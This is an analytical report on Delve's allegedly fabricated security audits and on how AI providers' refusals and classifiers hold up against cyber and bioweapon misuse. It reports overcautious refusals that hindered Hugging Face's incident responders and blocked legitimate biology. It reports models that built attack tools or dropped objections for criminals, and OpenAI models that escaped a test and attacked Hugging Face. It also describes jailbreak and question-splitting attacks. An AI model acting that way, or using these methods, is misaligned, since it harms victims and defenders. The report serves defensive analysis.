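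The same statement alleged that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretenses, copied internal data and used it for a smear campaign. If true, this is a reason to distrust DeepDelver's motives and choice of examples. It doesn't make the drafts less genuine, because Kaushik described the stolen file as Delve's own audit tracking spreadsheet. DeepDelver says the drafts already contained the license number of the audit firm Accorp, but Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the consultancy blog Development Corporate. The denial is difficult to reconcile with the leaked files, and it doesn't establish whether the firms were affiliated.

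### A real audit with untested claims

Lovable, which makes an AI tool for building software and is one of Delve's best-known customers, used a different auditor, Prescient Assurance. DeepDelver accepts that Prescient wrote its own tests and conclusions for Lovable, but says that Delve supplied the template for the description. The description mentions private network connections and specially guarded servers for administrators. Neither appears in the list of controls, so the report has no test results for a buyer who relies on them, although the auditor's opinion does cover whether the description is fair.

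The gap is wider in the report on Duos Edge, a subsidiary of a Nasdaq-listed company, if DeepDelver has read it correctly. The report's description says the audit covered all five categories of criteria, but its controls and tests cover only security. A buyer who chose Duos Edge because its privacy controls had supposedly been audited would be relying on tests that the report doesn't contain.

These gaps and fabricated evidence need different remedies. Delve has offered its customers free repeat audits by independent firms, and an honest auditor would catch fabricated evidence. But if the new auditor tests the same list of controls, a measure missing from the list will remain untested. To find such a gap, the buyer has to compare the description with the tests or ask the seller for evidence about the particular threat.

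### Customers, investors and courts

Several AI companies left Delve without waiting for a ruling. Inc. reported that Lovable, the dictation service Wispr Flow and 11x, which sells AI sales agents, had announced that they were moving to rival platforms. Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its program by early April, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026). Kocalar described this as "parting ways".

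The accusation reached the courts after an attack on LiteLLM, a widely used software library that connects programs to language models. BerriAI, the company that develops it, had obtained certifications through Delve for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, an international security standard. In late March 2026, attackers took over the credentials for publishing LiteLLM and released two versions containing code that stole passwords and keys. The versions were available for about 40 minutes, but thousands of systems installed them. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, confirmed on March 31 that it was among the victims.

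ComplianceHub.Wiki, a trade site, describes the resulting lawsuit against Mercor, Delve and BerriAI in a federal court in Texas. In an amended complaint filed on April 5, Heidi White and Kristen Beltran, who seek to represent everyone affected, allege that at least 494 compliance reports were fabricated, which matches the number of SOC 2 drafts in the leak. The site noted that month that the allegations were unproven and that no court had found any defendant liable. Mercor faced at least seven class actions by April 23, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, but the first three were against Mercor alone.

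Even if the certifications were worthless, the plaintiffs would still need to show that Mercor, which wasn't a Delve customer, relied on LiteLLM's certifications, and that a genuine audit would have protected the publishing credentials. An auditor might have insisted on stronger protection for the credentials, or might never have looked at them if BerriAI's description covered only its commercial service. In their complaint, the plaintiffs treat LiteLLM's later decision to recertify through Vanta, a competitor of Delve, as an implicit acknowledgment that the old certifications were inadequate. LiteLLM could equally have been trying to reassure customers, who would have doubted the old certifications even if they were sound.

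### Who pays the auditor

The seller chooses and pays the auditor, writes the description of its own system and picks the controls. The buyer, who will suffer if the report is wrong, usually has no say in these choices. An auditor known for finding problems risks losing business to one who isn't. A platform like Delve adds another interested party, because it sells speed and can steer customers toward auditors in its own network. Delve says customers are free to bring their own auditor. According to DeepDelver, Delve's staff told customers that Delve had never failed an audit.

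Some audits may involve very little checking, judging by their prices. Delve first quoted DeepDelver's employer 15,000 dollars for SOC 2, then accepted 6,000 dollars with ISO 27001 and a penetration test (a commissioned attack to find weaknesses) included. A director of one audit firm later offered DeepDelver both audits for less than 2,000 dollars, though DeepDelver has not published the messages. At 100 dollars an hour, that would pay for less than 20 hours of work across both standards.

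Accounting checks for this through peer review, in which one firm examines another's work. The security vendor Lema points out that a new firm can enroll and start issuing reports before anyone has reviewed it. In May 2026, the AICPA told peer reviewers to look for risks in high-volume SOC 2 work, as Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports. The AICPA also planned to expand its oversight of these reviews from June 1, according to the compliance firm CertPro. Closer review should make it riskier to sign a report without doing the work, but the seller will still choose the controls.

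### Whether audits help anyway

Defenders of SOC 2 can argue that even a routine audit pushes young companies to take basic precautions they would otherwise put off. DeepDelver's account partly supports this. Each employee spent about two hours on Delve's tasks, including half an hour securing a laptop and taking screenshots to prove it, and some of that work was presumably useful. However, a few laptops had no disk encryption, and DeepDelver says Delve still approved the company under the health privacy law HIPAA.

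Customers who asked follow-up questions put stronger pressure on DeepDelver's company. When they asked to see the penetration test and the risk assessment, the company scrambled to do the work properly and lost several deals in the meantime. Many other customers never opened the report. Clarence Chio, who runs the software vendor Coverbase, argues that this is normal and that buyers relax and move on once they have a report.

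Comparing breach rates at certified and uncertified companies wouldn't easily show whether certification reduces breaches. Certified companies may have been more careful to begin with. They may also hold more valuable data and be better at noticing thefts, which would make certification look useless or even harmful. A fairer test would follow similar companies, some of which had to get certified because a large customer suddenly demanded it.

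The case for audits is easier to make by looking at individual controls. Lisa Gill, who is suing Mercor on behalf of a proposed class of more than 40,000 people, alleges that the company had no multi-factor authentication, didn't encrypt sensitive data and failed to monitor its systems for suspicious activity. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, a SOC 2 audit would normally examine these controls. If Gill is right, an honest auditor using an ordinary checklist could have found serious weaknesses at Mercor before the attackers did.

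## Refusals in coding models and what criminals ask for

The controls in a SOC 2 report protect a company's own systems and data. Companies that sell AI models also claim to protect outsiders from criminals who would use the models to harm them, by making such use harder. This is difficult with coding models, which write and run software on a user's instructions, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to break in.

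### What Anthropic claims and tests

In September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.1 is for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is only for vetted users. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) that Fable's safeguards target "misuse by bad actors", such as attacks on critical public infrastructure, and in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that it blocks most security work on its general models to limit what malicious actors can do with them. The claimed threat is a criminal who uses the model directly, rather than a stranger who hides instructions in an email.

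Fable has a filter in addition to its trained refusals. A probe reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and flags anything related to security. A second language model examines the flagged conversations and helps decide which to block. In most products, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 does. This claim is narrower and much easier to support than a claim that the safeguards stop criminals.

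Anthropic tested the filter on harmful requests, and it caught nearly all of them. Without the filter, the model refused malicious coding tasks about as often as other recent Claude models. Testers also tried to defeat the filter with jailbreaks, custom software and groups of cooperating agents. Anthropic found no jailbreak of critical severity and describes breaking the safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible.

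The attackers in these tests either ask for something recognizably harmful or work hard to get past the filter, so the results are much less informative about criminals who sound like ordinary customers. To measure false alarms in one test, Anthropic had a language model pick out real sessions that looked purely defensive, then counted how many the filter blocked. If an attacker's session had looked purely defensive, Anthropic would have counted blocking it as a false alarm.

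Another of Anthropic's tests, an automated audit of Mythos 5.1's behavior, came closer to this situation. The model accepted claims of authorization that it couldn't verify "somewhat more readily" than Claude Opus 5 did.

### The recovered logs

Coding tools often save conversations on the user's computer. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, published a study of records that criminals and others had left on machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. The users had exposed the records online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

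Talos sorted the activity into three kinds. Some people used a model as a software engineer to write malicious code. Others used one to run criminal operations on a larger scale. A third group searched for security flaws, either for the rewards that companies pay for reporting them or for worse purposes. Most of those who met a refusal got what they wanted anyway, and Talos found no sophisticated technique for tricking the models. The cases differ a good deal, however, in what refusals achieved:

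| Operation | Result | Effect of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Tool for flooding websites with traffic, run from nearly 2,000 Android TVs | A basic working tool | The model objected repeatedly, but only after building the tool |
| Bulk email to tens of millions of old addresses | A working but faulty platform | The model objected, then withdrew the objection |
| Theft of passwords and keys through a published flaw | Data from 54 targets | Unknown, because no conversation survives |
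| Attacks on small apps inside Telegram | A stolen database of over 1,300 users | The first model refused, and the operator switched to one without safeguards |
| Automated break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia | Several successful intrusions | Little or none |
| Probing of Brazilian websites | About 1.9 million passwords tried, with no successful login | The model refused some requests and carried out similar ones |

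Many of these people's requests were for ordinary technical work. The bulk mailer used the model as the project's main developer, to set up mail servers and databases, build dashboards and find out why they kept crashing. Another operator, who ran cryptocurrency-mining software on other people's computers, asked a model to repair a login service and schedule routine jobs. Talos found no conversation connecting the model to the mining software itself. A filter that recognizes attack code won't stop this kind of help, because legitimate companies need the same things.

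### How far to trust the logs

Talos doesn't report how many people or logs it studied, or how often the models refused, so its finding that "most actors" got around the safeguards isn't enough to calculate a failure rate. The study also can't show how well Fable 5.1's filter works, because it came out before that model did.

The sample also favors people who kept using the tools. Suppose 100 people try to use a coding model for crime. Seventy give up after one refusal, and the other 30 continue for 50 sessions each. The safeguard has deterred most of them, but about 96% of the recorded sessions (1,500 of 1,570) come from people it failed to stop. Those who gave up may also have deleted the program or left nothing worth finding.

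The sample is also biased toward careless people, because Talos could study only those who had exposed their own records. If they got past the safeguards with simple methods, more careful people probably could too.

The models' help also had limits. Talos concludes that how much users gain depends largely on their existing skill. Novices could produce tools that technically worked but struggled to improve them. The bulk mailer, who knew a lot about email and less about programming, spent much of the time having the model fix its own earlier mistakes. The messages failed a standard authentication check throughout the recorded period, and Gmail eventually began limiting them. In another case, a model tried to take over a video-streaming server and failed. Skilled users did far better, and some built automated systems for finding previously unknown flaws.

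This makes refusals more likely to work against novices than the main finding suggests. Someone who can't repair a tool has to keep going back to the model, which can refuse each new request. The person with the Android TVs had a basic tool but then spent a long time arguing with the model over further work.

### Who is asking and what they own

One set of logs came from an apparently legitimate researcher working for a private program on Bugcrowd, a platform where companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. The researcher's instructions listed which systems were in scope, and the model helped produce more than 40 findings. Other users asked for very similar work on systems they may have had no permission to test. Talos often couldn't tell the two groups apart, even with the full conversation and time to investigate.

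They differ in whether the system's owner has given permission. The model receives only the text of the conversation, so although it can request proof of permission, as it did in several of the logs, it usually cannot check the answer.

The same problem arose in the bulk email case. The model correctly explained that a company may clean up a list of its own subscribers, but that sending "account updates" to strangers comes close to phishing. It then accepted that the addresses belonged to former users of the operator's site. Elsewhere, the operator had described the lists as other companies' audiences, including one of 20 million shoppers. The model was wrong about who owned the list, so more knowledge of the law wouldn't have helped.

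Refusals therefore address only criminals who reveal their intent in what they say or ask for. The claimed threat also includes criminals who do not, so the mismatch is in which actors the safeguard covers.

A developer can partly avoid the problem by blocking a whole type of work, whoever asks for it. Anthropic's filter does this, and for one kind of task it treats the form of the code as a clue to who is asking. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, the form programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the form customers usually receive. Defenders normally have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version. This guess is sensible but can be wrong about both groups, because attackers can download the source code of open-source software, and defenders who analyze malicious programs usually have only the compiled version.

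Blocking more requests stops more attackers but also hinders more defenders. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for it to release its strongest security abilities widely, and that it knew of no other developer that had. It said that making safeguards both strong and precise enough was a major challenge.

### A test of harmless-looking questions

Some criminals don't need to hide their purpose, because no single request reveals it. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who used a language model to apply for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, which many honest applicants also want.

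Brown and colleagues argue that the usual safety tests miss this kind of misuse for two reasons. Many tests consist of openly harmful requests so easy that an attacker could get the answers from a web search or a weaker model without safeguards. Other tests contain harder questions that models don't refuse. Two versions of Claude answered more than 99.9% of the questions in one leading collection, so that collection can't measure how well refusals work.

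They therefore built a benchmark of questions that are both difficult and normally refused. GPT-4.1 rewrote existing questions to make them more dangerous. Three strong models then answered them without refusing, and the researchers kept the questions on which all three agreed. They then kept only those that Claude refused and that two weaker models usually got wrong. Of 4,800 candidates, 4,042 passed the first filter, 1,227 passed the second, and 50 remained. All 50 are about biology, where the main fear is weapons. The researchers made only 15 questions on cybersecurity.

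The simulated attacker has a weak model without safeguards and limited access to a strong model with them. The weak model divides the problem into harmless-looking questions, the strong model answers those it is willing to answer, and the weak model combines the results. The researchers compared this with asking directly and with four known jailbreak methods. The results for five of the seven strong models show the share of the 50 questions answered correctly:

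| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Divided into harmless-looking questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |

GPT-5's safeguards worked well against direct questions and fairly well against jailbreaks, so a test limited to those would have made it look safe. But dividing the problem into smaller questions got around most of that protection, and GPT-5 answered 48.3% of them.

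GPT-5 gave the attacker an uplift of about 25 percentage points, not 49. Brown and colleagues define "misuse uplift" as the attacker's success rate with the strong model minus the weak model's rate alone. The questions were multiple choice with four options, so guessing would get about 25% right, and the weak model did little better than that.

How much a refusal hinders an attacker also depends on what the attacker already has. When the researchers replaced the small free model with the much larger Qwen3-235B, which anyone can download, it answered 73% of the questions by itself, and help from GPT-5 did not improve that score. The score may be inflated, because a Qwen3 model was one of the three whose agreement determined the right answers. Even so, refusals by commercial models hinder attackers less as free models improve.

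For coding models, the benchmark is better evidence about the method than about the size of the effect. Dividing the problem helped less on the 15 cybersecurity questions, partly because the strong models refused fewer of them in the first place. Answering questions about an attack is also easier than carrying one out. Still, the logs contain a real example from the break-ins in Southeast Asia, where the attackers' software gave each agent only a small part of an operation and Talos saw almost no refusals.

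### Why detection needs a memory

If no single request looks harmful, a filter that examines requests one at a time has little to detect. Brown and colleagues scored filters by the chance that they rank a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect filter 1. Llama Guard, a widely used filter, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the harmless-looking questions. After training on examples of the attacks, it scored 0.89 and 0.76 respectively.

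The researchers then had the detector store up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, from a history of up to 400, and assess them together. This raised the score of a larger model, Llama-3-70B, from 0.71 to 0.86, but the specially trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Both still raised many false alarms when attackers asked many innocent questions between harmful ones.

False alarms matter because few users are criminals. If a provider has a million users, 100 of them criminals, a detector that flags 90% of the criminals and 1% of everyone else will flag 90 criminals and about 10,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in 100 flagged users would be a criminal. The provider can use such a detector to decide whom to investigate, but blocking everyone it flags would be unfair and bad for business.

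A memory also requires stored conversations. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, to help it deal with malicious activity. Thirty days is long enough to connect many sessions, but the attackers in Southeast Asia ran several campaigns over several months. The provider could miss part of such a pattern unless it keeps warnings longer than conversations.

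Someone with several accounts can also divide the work among them, so a memory tied to one account may never contain enough to raise suspicion. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that each new account takes time and may require another means of payment, and that rapid switching can itself look suspicious. Stolen accounts are harder to detect. Cisco told Axios that some of the people in its study appeared to be using compromised business accounts. The provider of such an account sees a company with a long, innocent history and a verified payment method. To notice the thief, it has to look for a change in how the account is used, or for similar activity across accounts that seem unrelated.

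### When refusals block the defenders

In July 2026, an automated attacker broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. To investigate, the company first tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial models hosted by other companies. The log was full of real attack commands, and the requests were blocked by the providers' safeguards, which "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused much of the work.

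Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. Cisco Talos later said in a newsletter that the refusal had delayed the response. In its own account, Hugging Face doesn't mention a delay and says that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The refusal probably did Hugging Face little lasting harm because the company had the computers and expertise to run another model, which a small hospital might not have.

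The attacker was a group of OpenAI's models that had escaped from a security test. The incident shows that refusals can hinder a victim while having no effect on the attacker. It doesn't show that criminals can get around refusals, because OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards for the test. Hugging Face said the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a suitable model of their own ready before an attack.

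Anthropic has tried to reduce such mistakes. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it admitted that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal", as CyberScoop reported. By November, early tests of Fable 5.2 showed about 60% fewer blocks on security work than with Fable 5.1 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the fall in blocks alone doesn't establish that, since a filter that missed more attacks would also block less. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and the writing of attack code, including for professionals who do this work legally.

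### Checking identity before access

With verified access, the provider checks who a user is, which the model can't tell from the text, and then loosens the safeguards for that person or organization. OpenAI introduced such a program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. In October, Anthropic merged two earlier programs into a new version of its Cyber Verification Program, with three levels called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. The higher levels have fewer blocks and stricter requirements for identity checks and security, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean programming forum.

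Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins and analyzing malicious software. According to an Anthropic help page, independent researchers can apply for it, but only organizations can get Red Team Access, which penetration testers need. A self-employed tester with a valid contract could therefore be a legitimate user but be unable to qualify as an individual.

The program is free, but participants must let Anthropic retain their data. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's help page, companies whose agreements normally prevent Anthropic from storing their data can set up a separate workspace that allows it. The retention requirement is a serious condition for a company investigating a break-in, because the evidence may contain passwords and customers' records. Hugging Face saw an advantage in using a local model because none of the stolen credentials left its own systems.

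Applicants also have to wait for approval, so an organization that only realizes it needs access during an attack will get it too late. Defenders may wait longer for new models, too. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, but didn't open it to applicants through the program until October 6. Before then, only some vetted American organizations had it. Business customers can use Mythos without applying, though, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and suggests repairs.

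A verified account is also more valuable to a thief because its safeguards are weaker. Anthropic seems to have planned for this. By December 15, 2026, members with Defense Access must use a phishing-resistant login method and stop using API keys, the long codes that let software use an account without a person logging in. These rules address the stolen accounts that Cisco described, but cause some inconvenience to companies whose tools rely on API keys.

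Besides the user's identity, the model was missing evidence that the user had permission. Anthropic's usage policy still applies to verified users, but a real penetration tester can attack a company that never hired them, and the model has only the tester's word that the company agreed. Model providers could reduce this problem by borrowing a method from the organizations that issue security certificates for websites, which have applicants prove they control a site by placing a particular file on it or changing its settings. A provider could ask for the same proof before letting an agent attack the site. That would work for websites and many servers, but not for the bulk mailer's list, because the operator's own records would be the only evidence that those people had signed up.

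## Safeguards against biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons rest on a much narrower threat model than its safeguards against hacking, which cover anyone with bad intentions. The company published part of this threat model in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 was the first model to launch under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that might help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed these protections, but applied them as a precaution because it couldn't rule that out.

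### The attacker Anthropic describes

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) considers attackers, acting alone or in groups, who have a basic scientific or technical education. Anthropic expects them to need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. Because the model refuses such questions, they would also need what Anthropic calls a "highly effective universal jailbreak", which works across the whole subject and leaves the answers detailed and correct. Anthropic counts only the harm that AI makes possible beyond what an attacker could have done with the tools available in 2023.

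Some threats are outside this model. Anthropic says in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it doesn't aim to stop jailbreaks that work only on some questions, or to keep people from single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. The deployment report adds that protection is weaker when an attacker needs only a little help, or pursues a kind of weapon that Anthropic hasn't focused on. The company thinks both cases are less likely but is uncertain. Outsiders can't judge the second case because Anthropic doesn't publish the details of its threat models.

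The report lists seven ways an attacker might get lasting help:

| Route | Why Anthropic thinks it rare or unlikely |
|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak that anyone can find online | Such jailbreaks are hard to discover, and Anthropic expects to notice and fix them quickly |
| A universal jailbreak the attacker discovers alone | Other people would probably find it too, and Anthropic would hear of it |
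| A universal jailbreak obtained privately, for example on the black market | Every buyer would have to keep it secret |
| A trusted customer's exemption from the filters | Anthropic vets and monitors these customers |
| Theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Security controls make theft very difficult |
| A copy that someone else stole and shared | Anthropic would probably notice and act to shut it down |
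| Questions about harmless-looking topics | The filters are designed to block such attempts |

The first route worries Anthropic most, because in 2025 anyone could find jailbreaks online that got past the refusals of most models. Anthropic's answer to the last route is the least convincing, since it only restates the filters' purpose. Brown and colleagues used this route when they attacked Claude models with harmless-looking questions, but those models came out before the ASL-3 filters, so the results don't show that the filters fail. Still, the published report describes no test in which an attacker splits a project into innocent questions.

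OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described a similar attacker in less detail. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" threshold at meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats. It defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background and measures the help against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) describes actors with low to medium resources and defines the harm as additional expected damage on a severe scale. Neither framework specifies how long the attacker would need the model or which jailbreaks are out of scope, so it is harder to tell whether a given test fits the threat.

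### How the filters serve the threat model

Anthropic's main safeguard is a pair of real-time classifiers, one for the user's messages and one for the model's answers. Other classifiers check traffic afterwards, when speed matters less, for jailbreaks that got through.

The defender's job is much easier if, as assumed, attackers need many answers. If a filter misses one harmful request in ten, an attacker who needs 30 answers and rewords each question until it gets through will make about 300 requests, of which 270 set off an alarm. An attacker who needs only one answer sets off about nine. A universal jailbreak removes this advantage because it gets all 30 answers without setting off an alarm. This is why Anthropic pays up to 26,000 dollars to anyone who reports one, which works out to as much as 520 dollars an hour for a skilled tester who needs 50 hours to find a good one.

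Anthropic's classifiers blocked nearly all attacks in its published tests, but both tests used attacks the company already knew about, so they provide little evidence about new ones. In one, Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions, producing about 10,000 test cases, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. In the other, they blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks that had succeeded in an earlier bug bounty, compared with 93.1% for the previous system.

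A public challenge is better evidence on new attacks. Anthropic asked people to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four managed all eight. Those four each needed at least 33 hours and averaged 50.

However, the challenge tested earlier classifiers trained on chemical weapons, while the main threat is biological weapons. The classifiers Anthropic deployed were also smaller and had to raise fewer false alarms, and Anthropic acknowledges that they might be less robust. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic tested its claim more directly by running bug bounties against three generations of its production classifiers for biological weapons.

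Anthropic expected a universal jailbreak to be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. Over a three-month project, that could mean 9 to 18 days of access. An attacker could save up questions for those days, so the forecast is reassuring only if the attacker needs ongoing advice, or if the jailbreak makes the answers much worse. Anthropic expects both, but concedes that someone might quickly get a useful plan from the model and carry it out without further help.

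### What the filters cost

Filters use computing power and block some legitimate questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), the research paper behind Anthropic's system, reported a 23.7% increase in computing and a 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals on ordinary traffic. A later paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), describes a more efficient design in which a light classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. This design refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used a fortieth as much computing as a system that ran the stronger classifier on every exchange.

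Biologists are a small share of users, so a false-alarm rate averaged over all traffic can be low even when a classifier often flags their legitimate questions. When Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of recent jailbreaks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false-alarm rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. In August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of diverted biology questions by about 85% in its tests. People can now ask about symptoms or lab results, but the classifier still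 diverts questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic concedes that this makes Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development, though scientists can apply for vetted access. As with security work, Anthropic blocks whole topics because a classifier can't reliably distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker by their questions.

### A route missing from the list

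Anthropic pays contractors to talk to its models and rate their answers. For their first eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms these contractors used (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging.

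Anthropic did not consider the contractor platforms in its February 2026 risk report. The closest of the seven routes is the exemption for trusted customers, but Anthropic said it vetted those customers itself. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even the novices in Anthropic's threat model.

Anthropic later had a model search every message sent through these platforms. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful could have had either good or bad purposes. The company thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. Even so, it raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, and said that similar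 unknown problems now seemed more likely.

A more accurate classifier would have made no difference, because nobody had connected the classifier to this traffic. The written threat model didn't prevent the mistake either, but it included a promise of protection against attackers who obtain an exemption, so outsiders can identify which part of the claim was wrong.

### Whether novices gain anything

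Withholding a model's help achieves little if novices gain nothing from it. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether they do by giving 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but no experience in biology, up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight people had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards and a jailbreak written by an expert.

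The group with the unprotected model wrote significantly better plans than the other two groups. The group with the jailbroken model did no better than the group with only the internet, even though it had an extra day because of technical problems. This suggests that the model helped and that the jailbreak removed much of that benefit. But a group of eight is too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the jailbroken model, and Anthropic cautions that other jailbreaks may degrade the answers less.

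Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested laboratory performance by randomly assigning 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. From June to August 2025, the novices attempted laboratory tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. The people judging the results didn't know who had used a model.

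Four or five people in each group completed the core workflow (5.2% of those with language models and 6.6% of those without). The model users did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of model users succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others, but even that could be chance. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

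The result is good evidence that a chatbot in mid-2025 could not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence against a smaller effect. So few participants finished that a trial would need about 300 people per group to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling of the completion rate. There is also no reason to think the participants resembled the rare person who would spend months on a weapon.

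Anthropic's findings on whether newer models give more help are mixed. In August 2026, the company said that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor significant help. In September, according to Anthropic, biology experts gave a later model, Mythos 5.1, a median helpfulness score of 2 out of 4, meaning it would save an expert meaningful time. They rated it no higher than Mythos 5. Two chemistry experts found it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero. Reviewers noticed wrong quantities and excessive optimism, which users without expertise tended to miss.

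That last weakness matters for the threat model because novices are the least able to catch such errors. It may also explain part of the gap between good written answers and poor laboratory results. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the November tests of Mythos 5.2, which again found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". Still, 13 of 16 participants in a defensive biology exercise said they couldn't have finished it in 16 hours without the model. None of these exercises repeats the laboratory trial with novices, so they don't show how much its result would change.

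Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, the American broadcaster WDBO reported, someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. Such cases confirm intent, but they don't show how close the person came to a weapon.

### From novices to experts and states

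Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and Anthropic treats its recent models as having crossed it. The second, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 doesn't cross this threshold, but restricted the model's most sensitive biology abilities anyway.

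The second threshold used to cover any model that could "significantly help" such a team. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that the main scenario is a model replacing scarce experts, but worries that Anthropic now considers only that scenario. The objection is fair, because a model that helps several ordinary specialists work much faster might enable a new weapon without replacing anyone. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* calls for new tests of this threshold and for independent risk assessments, which would reduce the company's freedom to interpret its own rule.

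The claimed attacker has also changed. Anthropic justified the broad filter on Fable 5 by citing an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programs. A state could create a plausible research company to apply for vetted access, or try to steal the model's weights. The security half of the original ASL-3 measures was designed to stop thieves who don't work for states. A filter that stops a novice for months may therefore do little against a government, and the challenge with 339 volunteers didn't simulate an attack by one.

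### The weakest capable model

A filter on Claude only prevents misuse of Claude, so whether it protects the public depends on what else an attacker can use. In Schneier's attack tree terms, the available models form an OR node, meaning the attacker needs only one of them and can choose whichever capable enough model is easiest to misuse.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared four companies' leading models in July 2026 for the research organization FAR.AI. They tried 1,000 random combinations of common jailbreak techniques and 500 that experts put together. The requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas.

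| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attempts | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attempts | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

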